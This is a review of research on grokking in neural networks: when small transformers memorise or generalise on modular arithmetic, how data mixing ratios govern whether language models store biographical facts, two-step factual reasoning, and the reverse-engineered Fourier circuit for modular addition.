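The second, more surprising prediction was that if memorizing is more efficient on small datasets, a network that already generalizes should stop doing so when most of its training data is removed. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the whole table until it got every sum right, and then continued training on a subset. The network kept answering the removed sums correctly if the subset was large enough. With too small a subset, it still got the remaining examples right but lost the ability to answer the others, which they called ungrokking. Test accuracy went from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes.

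When a network trained from scratch on 1,000 examples fails to generalize, it may not have learned the rule yet. In ungrokking, the network has already learned the rule and then loses it. This is strong evidence that the number of examples affects which solution training favors, not only how long the network takes to find one.

Two facts count against the explanation that the network had seen the removed sums earlier and forgot them, as networks often do when their training data changes. In one set of these runs, the starting network got its answers almost entirely from the general method, so it had few stored answers to forget. Forgetting also usually happens when new training examples overwrite old knowledge, and these runs added no new examples.

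Third, Varma and colleagues predicted that the strength of weight decay would not matter. Doubling it doubles the penalty on both circuits, so it should not change which one has the smaller penalty. When they repeated the ungrokking experiment with different strengths, the curves of test accuracy against subset size almost coincided. They found the same on most of nine further tasks.

Kataria seems to contradict this, reporting that networks with weight decay below about 1 fail to generalize no matter how long they train. But no run in that study lasted more than 150,000 steps, and weak weight decay slows grokking, so the networks may just have needed more training. The two results are compatible if the strength of weight decay affects how soon a network generalizes but not which solution it would eventually reach.

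The efficiency account needs some weight decay, but networks can grok without any. Varma and colleagues regard this as the account's biggest limitation. They suspect that some other effect of training also favors efficient circuits.

### Networks that generalize halfway

Near the crossover, neither circuit has a clear advantage, and the network might end up with a mixture of the two and middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking, which their theory allows but does not require.

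In their mathematical model, giving a circuit strength *w* costs a penalty proportional to *w* raised to the power 2/κ, multiplied by *P*². Here *P* is the weight norm that the circuit needs at strength 1, and κ describes how quickly the output grows when the weights grow. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes over completely. If κ is below 2, the penalty grows faster than the strength, so dividing the work is cheaper and both circuits survive, with strengths proportional to

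*P* raised to the power −2κ / (2 − κ)

In their simulation, κ was 1.2 and the memorizing circuit had twice the *P* of the generalizing one. This makes the exponent −3, so the generalizing circuit should end up 2³ = 8 times as strong as the memorizing one.

To look for mixtures in real networks, they trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps and then generalized fully.

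Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would also have generalized fully with more training. If so, these networks were still moving from one solution to another, rather than being stable mixtures of two evenly matched circuits.

They also estimated how much each circuit contributed to the logit of the right answer. In the ungrokking runs, the ratio between the two contributions changed smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. The estimate is rough because it tends to attribute some of the memorizing circuit's contribution to the generalizing circuit. Still, it suggests that part of the sharp threshold comes from using accuracy as the score, the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

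### One task, several thresholds

Zhu and colleagues and Varma and colleagues both studied addition modulo 113, with one-layer transformers of the same width and the same learning rate and weight decay. Their results show how much the threshold depends on the procedure:

| Starting point | Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (Zhu and colleagues) | 1,500 | Below 50% |
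| Random weights (Zhu and colleagues) | 2,000 | 100% at about step 3,500 |
| Random weights (Varma and colleagues, one selected run) | 1,532 | About 55% from step 8 million, 100% from step 18 million |
| Random weights (Varma and colleagues, a semi-grokking run) | About 2,000 | About 70% |
| A network that already generalizes (Varma and colleagues) | 800 to 1,000 | About 70% |

The run with 1,532 examples took about 5,000 times as many steps as Zhu and colleagues' successful run with 2,000 examples. Each of their results took less than three hours on a single graphics processor, so their failed runs were probably far shorter than 18 million steps. Those runs show that 1,500 examples were too few for the training time allowed, but a longer run with almost the same number succeeded.

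The last two rows show that the dataset size at which a network reaches 70% depends on whether it started from random weights or from a general solution. It needed about 2,000 examples in one case and fewer than half as many in the other. If dataset size alone determined the balance between the circuits, the two numbers would be the same. Varma and colleagues raise this problem themselves and conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept". Many different circuits can carry out the same general method, some more efficiently than others, and the initial weights and the course of training affect which one the network finds.

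Another of their measurements supports this. At small dataset sizes, networks that started from a general solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The networks trained from scratch had therefore not reached the best solution available, so their failure to generalize does not prove that memorizing gives a lower loss than generalizing. Whether a network generalizes depends on the path of training as well as the amount of data.

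The efficiency account also helps explain why the text curves were smoother. According to Varma and colleagues, a sharp transition requires two distinct groups of circuits with none in between. That may be true of modular addition, where a half-correct rule is of little use. A network trained on film reviews can learn that "dreadful" is usually negative, then that "not dreadful" is milder, and each such piece of knowledge improves its score a little. Zhu and colleagues offer a related guess, that language needs messier internal representations than addition. Neither team tested its explanation.

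Varma and colleagues say they also do not know why the time to generalize rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks, or why generalizing circuits form more slowly.

### Separate clocks for memorizing and generalizing

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how fast networks of different sizes memorize and generalize. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the table for division modulo a prime number *p*. The generalization time was the number of epochs (passes over the training set) until the network got 99% of the test examples right. To measure the memorization time, they trained a network of the same size on an equal number of random examples, with no rule to learn, and counted the epochs until it got 99% of them right.

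Small networks often generalized without delay, even when they had room to memorize the training set. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For *p* = 107, the training set has 5,671 examples, and storing that many random answers would take about 49,000 weights. With 137,000 weights, at least one of ten runs still generalized as soon as it fit the training set, so spare capacity is not enough to make a network memorize first.

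Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, had attributed a similar pattern to lack of capacity. They trained networks on single-digit addition and subtraction but left out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest network that could learn the task, with about 1,460 weights, solved all four, while three larger ones solved none. They argue that the small network lacked the capacity to memorize and so had to learn the underlying pattern. Four problems are very little evidence, though, and the reported scores come from whichever point in training did best on a test that included those four. The small network also got none of the additions right when the numbers went up to 19. Lack of capacity may explain their result, but it can't explain why Song and Ye's networks generalized immediately, since those had capacity to spare.

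Song and Ye's explanation is that small networks generalize faster than they memorize. Both processes speed up as a network grows, but memorizing speeds up more. For *p* = 113, the formulas they fitted to their measurements predict that a network with 150,000 weights takes about 170 epochs to generalize and 880 to memorize. A network with 250,000 weights takes about 97 epochs to generalize and 90 to memorize. Larger networks should memorize before they generalize.

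Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking began, but was typically about 48% higher. Song and Ye count grokking as having begun when all ten runs at a given size show a delay, even of a single epoch. Their results therefore concern whether memorizing comes first at all, and provide little evidence about the very long delays that made grokking famous.

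The close relationship is also less impressive than it looks, because the generalization time and the delay are not independent. Song and Ye took both from the same test-accuracy curves. The crossing point also depends on how they measured memorization. They scored training accuracy with dropout on, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Scoring the same networks with dropout off made the memorization times two to fourteen times shorter, which would move the crossing point to smaller networks.

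### A limit near 168

The fitted formulas predict that no network of any size will grok consistently when *p* is above about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). In the runs behind these formulas, Song and Ye trained on half of the table, so a larger *p* means a larger training set, which slows memorizing considerably. In very large networks, the formula for memorization time levels off at about three epochs, while the one for generalization time keeps falling. Memorizing is therefore faster than generalizing only in networks of intermediate size. This range of sizes narrows as *p* rises and disappears at about *p* = 168.

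Song and Ye had fitted the formulas only to primes up to 139, so they could test the predicted limit on larger primes. They found five cases of consistent grokking above the limit: three at 173, one at 181 and one at 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199. They tested 18 network sizes at 197 and 19 at 199, ranging from roughly 100,000 to 10 million weights, with ten runs at each size.

The trend is in the expected direction, but these tests do not show that grokking disappears. At 199, 30 of the 190 runs still had some delay. Seven of the ten runs at one network size did, and Song and Ye would have counted that size as grokking consistently if they had stopped after the first five seeds.

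The formulas also failed in a way that can't be seen from the delays alone. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly at *p* = 197, the curves still crossed, at about 12 million weights, just above the size of the largest network tested. Slightly larger networks might therefore have grokked consistently, but the estimate of the crossing point is very uncertain, with an interval of about 3 million to 29 million.

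A simpler reason to expect shorter delays at large primes is that the networks there have more data relative to what they need. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network can learn the general features of modular addition from a number of examples proportional to *p* × log *p*. Raising *p* from 100 to 200 multiplies this number by about 2.3, but it multiplies the size of half of the table by four. The networks at larger primes therefore had far more data than they needed, and Zhu and colleagues also expect memorizing and generalizing to happen together when data is that plentiful. The lack of delays at 197 and 199 is consistent with both explanations.

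Changing *p* alters the number of possible answers as well as the number of examples. To separate the two, Song and Ye kept *p* at 197 and trained on a smaller share of the table, with five runs at each network size:

| Share of the table | Training examples | Smallest network that grokked in every run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 19,300 | None up to 10 million weights |
| 40% | About 15,400 | 760,000 weights |
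| 30% | About 11,600 | 210,000 weights |
| 25% | About 9,700 | 110,000 weights |

(The 50% row comes from the earlier test, with ten runs per size.) Grokking came back when the training set shrank, and with smaller training sets it appeared in smaller networks. Since the task was the same throughout, removing examples must have brought the delay back.

Song and Ye's account predicts this, because a model memorizes a smaller training set faster. But the model also learns the general rule more slowly from fewer examples, as Power and colleagues found, so removing data changes both speeds. To find out which change causes the delay, researchers would have to change one speed while holding the other fixed.

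## Experiments that change how often facts appear

The efficiency account relies on a rule that lets a model avoid storing each answer separately. Invented biographies follow no such rule, so a model has to store each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model can store when its training text contains nothing else, and found that the number grew steadily instead of jumping.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on sets of 10,000 to 10 million biographies. Each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. That is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the person's birth date, university, employer and other details. They calculated how much a model had stored from its loss on the words that state the facts. The limit was about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and it barely changed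 with the model's depth or width. A model with twice as many weights can therefore hold about twice as many facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight, so the number of bits per weight is less certain than the finding that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights.

When the models saw each useful fact 100 times, adding seven tokens of junk text for every useful token cut the useful knowledge they stored to about a twentieth of what they stored without junk. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models trained with junk stored about three-quarters as much as the junk-free models had stored after 100.

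### Biographies mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues mixed biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, and trained models of the Pythia design with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights on these mixtures. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, with five possible sentence patterns for each attribute. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model completed a sentence such as "[name]'s birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

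A model with 410 million weights, trained on 32 billion tokens and 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing at mixing ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but about 80% at 0.4. No other ratios were tested in this series, so recall could have jumped at a single ratio between 0.3 and 0.4 or climbed steeply over part or all of that range.

They took smaller steps with a model of 70 million weights and 320,000 biographies, and repeated each run with three seeds:

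| Mixing ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

This is a clear threshold followed by a gradual rise. The standard deviation between seeds was at most about three points, so chance differences between runs do not explain the rise. Gu and colleagues call it a phase transition, and they found a similar one when they fixed the ratio and increased the model's size. They also saw the pattern in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, but they trained those models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, with far fewer biographies. These short runs are weak evidence of what such models would recall after full training.

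In a run of fixed length, a higher mixing ratio also means more exposures per biography. Another set of runs with the 70-million-weight model separates the two, because Gu and colleagues made the runs with lower ratios longer:

| Mixing ratio | Tokens processed | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 billion | About 400 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | About 400 | 39.7% |
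| 0.8 | 16 billion | About 400 | 87.1% |

All three models were trained on the biographies equally often, but the first was also trained on about 51 billion tokens of web text, and the last on only about 3 billion. So the other text in the training data affects how much a model retains from the same number of exposures.

Much longer training did not help at a ratio of 0.2. The smaller model still failed after about 3,000 exposures, and the model with 410 million weights failed after about 200, although it had needed only about 100 to reach 80% accuracy at a ratio of 0.4.

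Gu and colleagues also measured how long the smaller model took to reach a given accuracy. Above a ratio of 0.4, halving the ratio roughly doubled the time, as it would if the model needed a fixed number of exposures. Below 0.4, the time grew much faster. At 0.25, the model took more than 2.9 times as long to reach 40% accuracy as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios. A finite run cannot show whether the time ever becomes infinite.

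### Scoring and format

Gu and colleagues found the same transition in the validation loss, which has no cutoff. Exact-match scoring therefore did not create the transition, although Schaeffer and colleagues showed that it can make gradual learning look sudden. It did affect the size of the scores. At a ratio of 0.4, the smaller model got 17% of the birth dates right but 46% of the birth cities, because a date counts as correct only if the day, month and year are all right.

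Learning the answer format is a poor explanation here too. A model trained without any biographies scored 0.00%. The 410-million-weight models that failed at ratios of 0.1 to 0.3 scored about 0.4%, which is what random guessing among the valid answers would give. These models had apparently learned to answer a birthplace question with a city, but not which city. In the MMLU experiment, by contrast, most of the jump came from learning the format.

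### What the same capacity is worth elsewhere

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing how useful a model's limited storage is for facts and for web text. Suppose a model can store *M* bits. Let *p* be the share of predictions in the biography data that depend on one particular fact, and let *r* be the mixing ratio. If loss is measured in bits, storing one more bit about a fact lowers the loss on the biographies by *p* and the loss on the whole mix by *r* × *p*. All the facts are equally common, so each bit lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has stored them all.

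For web text, each additional bit helps less than the last. Gu and colleagues assume that the web loss follows a power law, *C* + *A* × *M* to the power −α, where *C*, *A* and α are constants. Taking away one bit raises this loss by about α × *A* × *M* to the power −(α + 1). Web text makes up 1 − *r* of the mix, so storing facts is worthwhile when

*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × α × *A* × *M*^−(α + 1)

which rearranges to

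*r* / (1 − *r*) > α × *A* ÷ (*p* × *M*^(α + 1))

The model does better to use all its capacity for web text until the data reaches this ratio, when facts become a better use of it. The change is sharp because the facts are all equally valuable, so they become worth storing at nearly the same point.

For example, if α is 0.5, the critical value of *r*/(1 − *r*) is proportional to *M* to the power −1.5. Since 4^1.5 = 8, a model with four times the capacity has a critical value one-eighth as large. If the smaller model's critical mixing ratio is 0.4, its critical *r*/(1 − *r*) is about 0.67. The larger model's is about 0.083, which corresponds to a mixing ratio of about 0.077.

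This calculation sets α to 0.5 to simplify the arithmetic. Gu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.283, which turns the eightfold drop into a sixfold one. The calculation also considers only the first bit given to the facts. As facts take up space, less is left for web text, and each remaining bit becomes more valuable for modeling it.

The paper's theorem accounts for this with two thresholds. Let *H* be the number of bits needed to store all the facts. An ideal model learns none of them if *r*/(1 − *r*) × *p* is below the web gain per bit at capacity *M*, and all of them if that quantity is above the web gain per bit at capacity *M* − *H*. Between the two thresholds, it may learn some. The eightfold drop is exact for the first threshold. The second drops about elevenfold if the facts would fill a quarter of the smaller model.

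The theorem also assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information, and that training finds the best possible model for its capacity. It therefore describes only where training should end, so it cannot explain when recall rises within a run or why a plateau comes before the rise.

### How well the account fits

The account explains why the models failed to learn the biographies even though they had plenty of room. The 1.28 million biographies contain about 58 million bits, estimated from the number of possible values for each attribute. At 2 bits per weight, the larger model could hold about 820 million bits, so the biographies would fill only 7% of its capacity. If that 7% is better used for web text, an ideal model will still leave the biographies out.

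It also makes a surprising prediction, that throwing away some of the biographies should help. With the mixing ratio fixed, each remaining biography appears more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-weight model at a ratio of 0.2:

| Biographies kept | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | About 50 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | About 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | About 89 | 39.8% |
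| 640,000 | About 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | About 200 | 23.5% |

The percentages appear to be shares of the original 1.28 million, since none exceeds the share kept. If so, the model trained on 720,000 biographies recalled about 71% of the facts it saw. Removing the last 80,000 biographies raised the number of exposures per biography by 11% and took the model from almost no recall to its best result. This change is roughly as sharp as the theory predicts. At 2 bits per weight, 720,000 biographies would fill about 4% of the model's capacity, which puts the two thresholds about 5% apart.

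The ramp in the smaller model is harder to explain. The biographies would fill about 10% of its capacity, so a rise of only about 15% in *r*/(1 − *r*) should take the model from learning none of them to learning all of them. In the experiment, *r*/(1 − *r*) more than doubled between *r* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.45, but accuracy still reached only 58%.

The formula also doesn't fit the results well across the two model sizes. The larger model had about six times as many weights and four times as many biographies. Given the smaller model's threshold, a ratio between 0.25 and 0.3, the formula predicts a threshold of about 0.12 to 0.15 for the larger model, but that model recalled almost nothing at 0.2 or 0.3. Incomplete training may be the cause in both cases, since the theory assumes an ideal learner. In 32 billion tokens at a ratio of 0.3, the larger model was trained on each biography only about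 75 times, a quarter as often as the smaller one.

Gu and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by making some biographies more common than others within one dataset. They then measured how common a biography had to be for each model to recall 80% of its facts. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, while the theory predicts a power of 1.283. The theory therefore predicts that a model ten times as large can learn facts 19 times rarer, and the measured figure was about 14, which is reasonable agreement for such a simple theory.

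They then used text about real people, taking the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, each with ten paraphrases. They continued training a Pythia model with 410 million weights on a mix in which this text made up 10%, and tested whether it could give each person's year and month of birth. When they kept only half of the biographies, the model learned four times as many birth dates.

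Another method added very short versions of the text containing only the name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the mixing ratio fixed. When these short versions amounted to 30% of the original text, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many facts. This is consistent with a threshold in frequency, but the short versions also removed distracting detail and kept the date close to the name, which could have made the facts easier to learn at any frequency.

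Evidence from existing large models is weaker. Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, to estimate how popular a subject's Wikipedia page had to be before a model answered reliably. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the required popularity generally fell as a power law in model size. But page views, the measure of popularity, are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training, and almost any theory predicts that larger models know more obscure facts.

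None of these tests rules out forgetting as an alternative explanation. At a ratio of 0.2, the smaller model read about 160 million tokens between two exposures to the same biography, compared with 40 million at 0.8. If web text erases part of what the model learned from one exposure before the next, recall may never build up. Removing biographies or adding short versions also shortens the gap, so these methods should help under either explanation. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Chang and colleagues, who inserted facts during pretraining, measured how fast the model forgot them, and conjectured from this that such a threshold exists.

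If a model uses capacity for biographies that it would otherwise use for web text, it should predict web text slightly worse. Only the run with 720,000 biographies learned them, yet it ended with a web loss of 2.687, almost the same as the 2.688 of the run with 800,000. These results show no sign of the trade-off at the center of the explanation, though the effect may be too small to detect from one run of each size.

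A result from Allen-Zhu and Li also suggests that the learning process matters. When they put a special token in front of every useful passage, the damage from junk text fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token didn't make the facts more frequent or the model larger, so ideal use of capacity doesn't obviously explain such a large gain. More likely, the token helped the model learn which text was worth storing.

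*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) repeats the capacity explanation and describes a study in which removing training data helped models make better use of limited storage. This study supports the subsampling result but does not distinguish between the capacity and forgetting explanations.

### Facts that have to be combined

Similar transitions appear when there is a rule to learn. Gu and colleagues replaced the pages about slopes in a mathematics dataset with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. At a mixing ratio of 0.4, a model got 60% of the test problems right after seeing less than 5% of all possible problems, so it could not have done this by storing answers.

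Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a task that requires both stored facts and a rule. Suppose a model learns that Ada works for Acme and that Acme has its headquarters in Oslo. It should then be able to complete "Ada's employer has its headquarters in" without writing down the step in between. They call the single facts atomic and the two-step facts that follow from them inferred.

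The main setup had 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, or 40,000 atomic facts, and the model trained on all of them. The researchers derived two-step "inferred facts" from 95% of the atomic facts and trained the model on a random selection of these. The ordinary test used the inferred facts left out of training. The other 5% of atomic facts appeared in training only on their own, and the harder, out-of-distribution test combined them with each other.

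An eight-layer transformer trained on 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic one fit its training data in about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on the ordinary test had not passed 9.2%. That accuracy came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking. Accuracy on the harder test was still zero after 2 million steps.

A higher ratio of inferred to atomic facts made the model generalize sooner. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% on the ordinary test before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding entities and kept the ratio at 9, the delay in generalization, counted in passes over the data, stayed about the same. They concluded that grokking depends on a critical data distribution rather than the critical dataset size that earlier work had proposed.

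That conclusion departs less from the earlier work than it seems to. With 38,000 atomic facts and a ratio of 9, a network that memorizes everything has to store 380,000 facts. A network that has learned to combine facts needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 76,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so the advantage of combining stays at five to one. Raising the ratio increases only the memorizing network's total. This is the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues, applied to a task in which the general solution also grows with the dataset. Wang and colleagues make the same argument, and found that stronger weight decay sped up grokking, as they expected.

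By this count, memorizing would be less demanding only at ratios below 1. They used ratios from 3.6 to 18, so their results show how the ratio affects speed but do not locate a critical value.

The ratio is also hard to separate from the share of all possible inferred facts that the model sees. Each atomic fact can be followed by about 19 others, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of the possible inferred facts and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. When the number of entities changed, both stayed fixed. Power and colleagues had found that training on more of a modular arithmetic table shortens the delay, and these results could be another example of that effect.

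### Where the model keeps its facts

Wang and colleagues then looked inside the network to find out why it failed the harder test. They used the logit lens to see what information was present. This method converts an intermediate activation into the word the network would predict if it stopped there. To test whether the network used that information, they replaced single activations with ones from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed.

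After grokking, the network answered in two stages. The lower layers looked up the first fact and held the intermediate result, Acme in the example. The upper layers used it and the second relation to look up the headquarters. The intermediate result could already be read from the network when training accuracy first reached its maximum, but it had little effect on the answer then. Its influence grew smoothly during grokking. Wang and colleagues infer that the network at first answered mostly from memory and gradually built the second stage.

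The model fails the harder test because its upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, and training did not lead them to store facts that appeared only alone. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites a separate capacity analysis that also found that answering in two silent steps often forces a model to learn each fact twice.

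In a second task from Wang and colleagues, the model learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to compare two entities on an attribute. It again generalized only through grokking, but this time it also succeeded with facts it had never seen in a comparison. The lower layers looked up both values in parallel and the upper layers compared them, so the model needed only one copy of each fact instead of two.

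The researchers tested the explanation by making the first four layers of the network for the two-step task use the same weights as the last four. Facts stored in the lower half were then also available in the upper half. The modified network began to answer the harder questions, although much more slowly than the ordinary ones. Because the change targeted the suspected cause, the result is stronger evidence than the circuit diagram alone.

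### Later tests of two-step recall

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tested the two steps separately. A model could sometimes answer when the first fact had appeared only on its own in training, but never when the second fact had. This would be expected if the upper layers lacked a copy of the second fact. The paper adds that even success on the first step is fragile, because it depends on whether the two kinds of training example happen to produce similar internal representations.

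*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested a possible remedy, which was to present single facts at the position in the input where the model normally handles the second step. This was not enough on its own to make the model combine new facts. The effect of where a fact appears in training is therefore more complicated than the two-copy explanation suggests.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes the idea that a network first memorizes the answers and only later builds a route for combining facts. In its experiments, networks followed the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking, and the long delay came from fitting memorized facts into an existing structure. These networks shared weights between layers, unlike the main model of Wang and colleagues, so each description may be right for its own design. The grokked networks learned new facts faster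 in some settings but still transferred poorly to new domains.

For real-world questions, *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) proposes raising the ratio by adding inferred facts to the training data. It gives approximate thresholds of 3.6 for slow generalization and 18 for fast generalization, and warns that they depend on the network. These are also the lowest and highest ratios that Wang and colleagues used, so they may reflect the range of that experiment more than any real boundary.

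## What reverse engineering of trained networks shows

Wang and colleagues traced facts through a network by replacing single activations. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole computation on simpler tasks, most famously modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113, then used what they found to re-examine how it had learned.

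The network had one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. Each neuron added up its weighted inputs and output the total, or zero if the total was negative. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with weight decay. Every step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. The network fit its training set early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

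### Addition on a circle

The network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. The number *a* gets the angle 360° × *k* × *a* / *p*, where *p* is the size of the clock and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. When *k* is 1, the numbers go around the circle once in order, and when *k* is 2, they go around twice. Adding angles gives modular addition because a full turn leads back to the same place.

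The network does not store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, which are the coordinates of the points on the circle. It therefore has to find the coordinates of *a* + *b* from those of *a* and *b*, and it does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* × cos *B* − sin *A* × sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* × cos *B* + cos *A* × sin *B*

Finally, it gives every candidate answer *c* a score proportional to

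cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / *p*)

which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with *k* = 1. The number 3 sits at 216° and 4 sits at 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, where the number 2 sits, and 7 is indeed 2 modulo 5. The scores of the five candidates are in the second column of this table:

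| Candidate | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 0.69 higher than the closest wrong answers. Those wrong answers score poorly at the second frequency, so adding the two scores widens the gap to 2.5.

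On a clock of 113 numbers, any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. To give the right answer a probability of 99% against just one of them, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000, which takes large weights. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, the close rivals are the numbers 8 places away from the right answer. They score −0.99 at frequency 35, so adding the two frequencies rules them out. Numbers 16 places away score well at both frequencies, but only −0.65 at frequency 52.

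The identities require multiplication, which attention can perform. An attention head multiplies the information it carries from each number by a weight that depends on the numbers. In this network, two of the four heads computed such products, and the other two only made the incoming waves larger.

### Removing parts of the circuit

Waves in the weights are suggestive, but a network can contain a pattern that it does not use. Nanda and colleagues therefore ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced part of the computation and measured the loss again:

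| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the output except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the signals that carry the five frequencies | 5.27 |

A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.73, so removing the five frequencies made the network do worse than guessing. Removing everything else instead cut its loss by 70%. That drop was small in absolute terms, because the original network already gave the right answers almost all the probability, but it shows that the network did not need the rest.

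The results held up in four more runs with different seeds. These networks used the same method but only three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between runs. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

This is unusually good evidence about what a trained network computes. In most of the experiments on data size and mixing ratios, researchers could only infer from the scores that a network had stopped memorizing. Here they could test a specific alternative to memorization that explains why the network correctly answers sums it has never seen.

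### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished circuit, they used two progress measures to track how much of it was present at each point in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. It shows how well the general method would do without interference from the rest of the network. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training set when only the key frequencies are removed. It shows how well the network could still do by memorization.

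Training fell into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Low | Drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of the middle phase, training and test loss showed no visible change, but the network was replacing its memorized solution with a general circuit. Excluded loss rose because the memorized answers were getting worse, while training loss stayed flat because the general circuit made up for them. Test performance jumped only in the last phase, when the network removed the rest of its memorized solution.

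A memorizing circuit can hide a general one because both favor the right answer on training examples, but the memorizing circuit favors some arbitrary wrong answer on new ones. Suppose that over 1,000 epochs the general circuit's logit for the right answer rises steadily from 0 to 10, while the memorizing circuit's logit for a wrong answer falls steadily from 10 to 0. If we ignore all other answers, the probability of the right answer is 12% at epoch 400 and 88% at epoch 600. Accuracy on such examples jumps from 0 to 100% at epoch 500, even though both logits change at a constant rate throughout.

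The ablations support this explanation. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the half-trained networks, test accuracy improved. The network could already compute many of the right answers, but other parts of its output outweighed them.

They conclude that grokking is gradual rather than sudden, which is only partly right. The progress measures show a long preparation before the jump, but the last stage was still fast. In the example with two logits, the test loss falls steadily from 10 at the first epoch to about 2 by epoch 400. In the real network, the test loss stayed flat throughout circuit formation and then dropped suddenly. The total size of the weights also fell slowly at first and sharply during cleanup, so some change inside the network did speed up.

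Nanda and colleagues speculate that as the general circuit improves, the memorized answers do less to reduce the training loss but still incur the same weight decay penalty, so training removes them faster and faster. This explanation is close to Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument.

Another of their experiments shows that sudden improvement does not require memorization. They trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, using new random problems at every step. There are ten billion possible problems, so the network almost never saw the same one twice, and its training and test losses were the same. The loss still dropped abruptly several times as the network learned to compute one digit of the answer after another. When they trained on a fixed set of 700 problems, a gap between training and test loss appeared. Limited data thus seems to cause the delay between fitting the training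 data and generalizing, but not the abrupt drops.

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Both progress measures depend on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies off the finished network and then applied them to its earlier states. Since the frequencies differ between seeds, nobody could have computed the same measures while the network was training. Nanda and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and take the highest value. This works without knowing which frequencies a network will use, but it still requires knowing that the network will use waves. Researchers would not know what to measure for a task whose general method they have not worked out.

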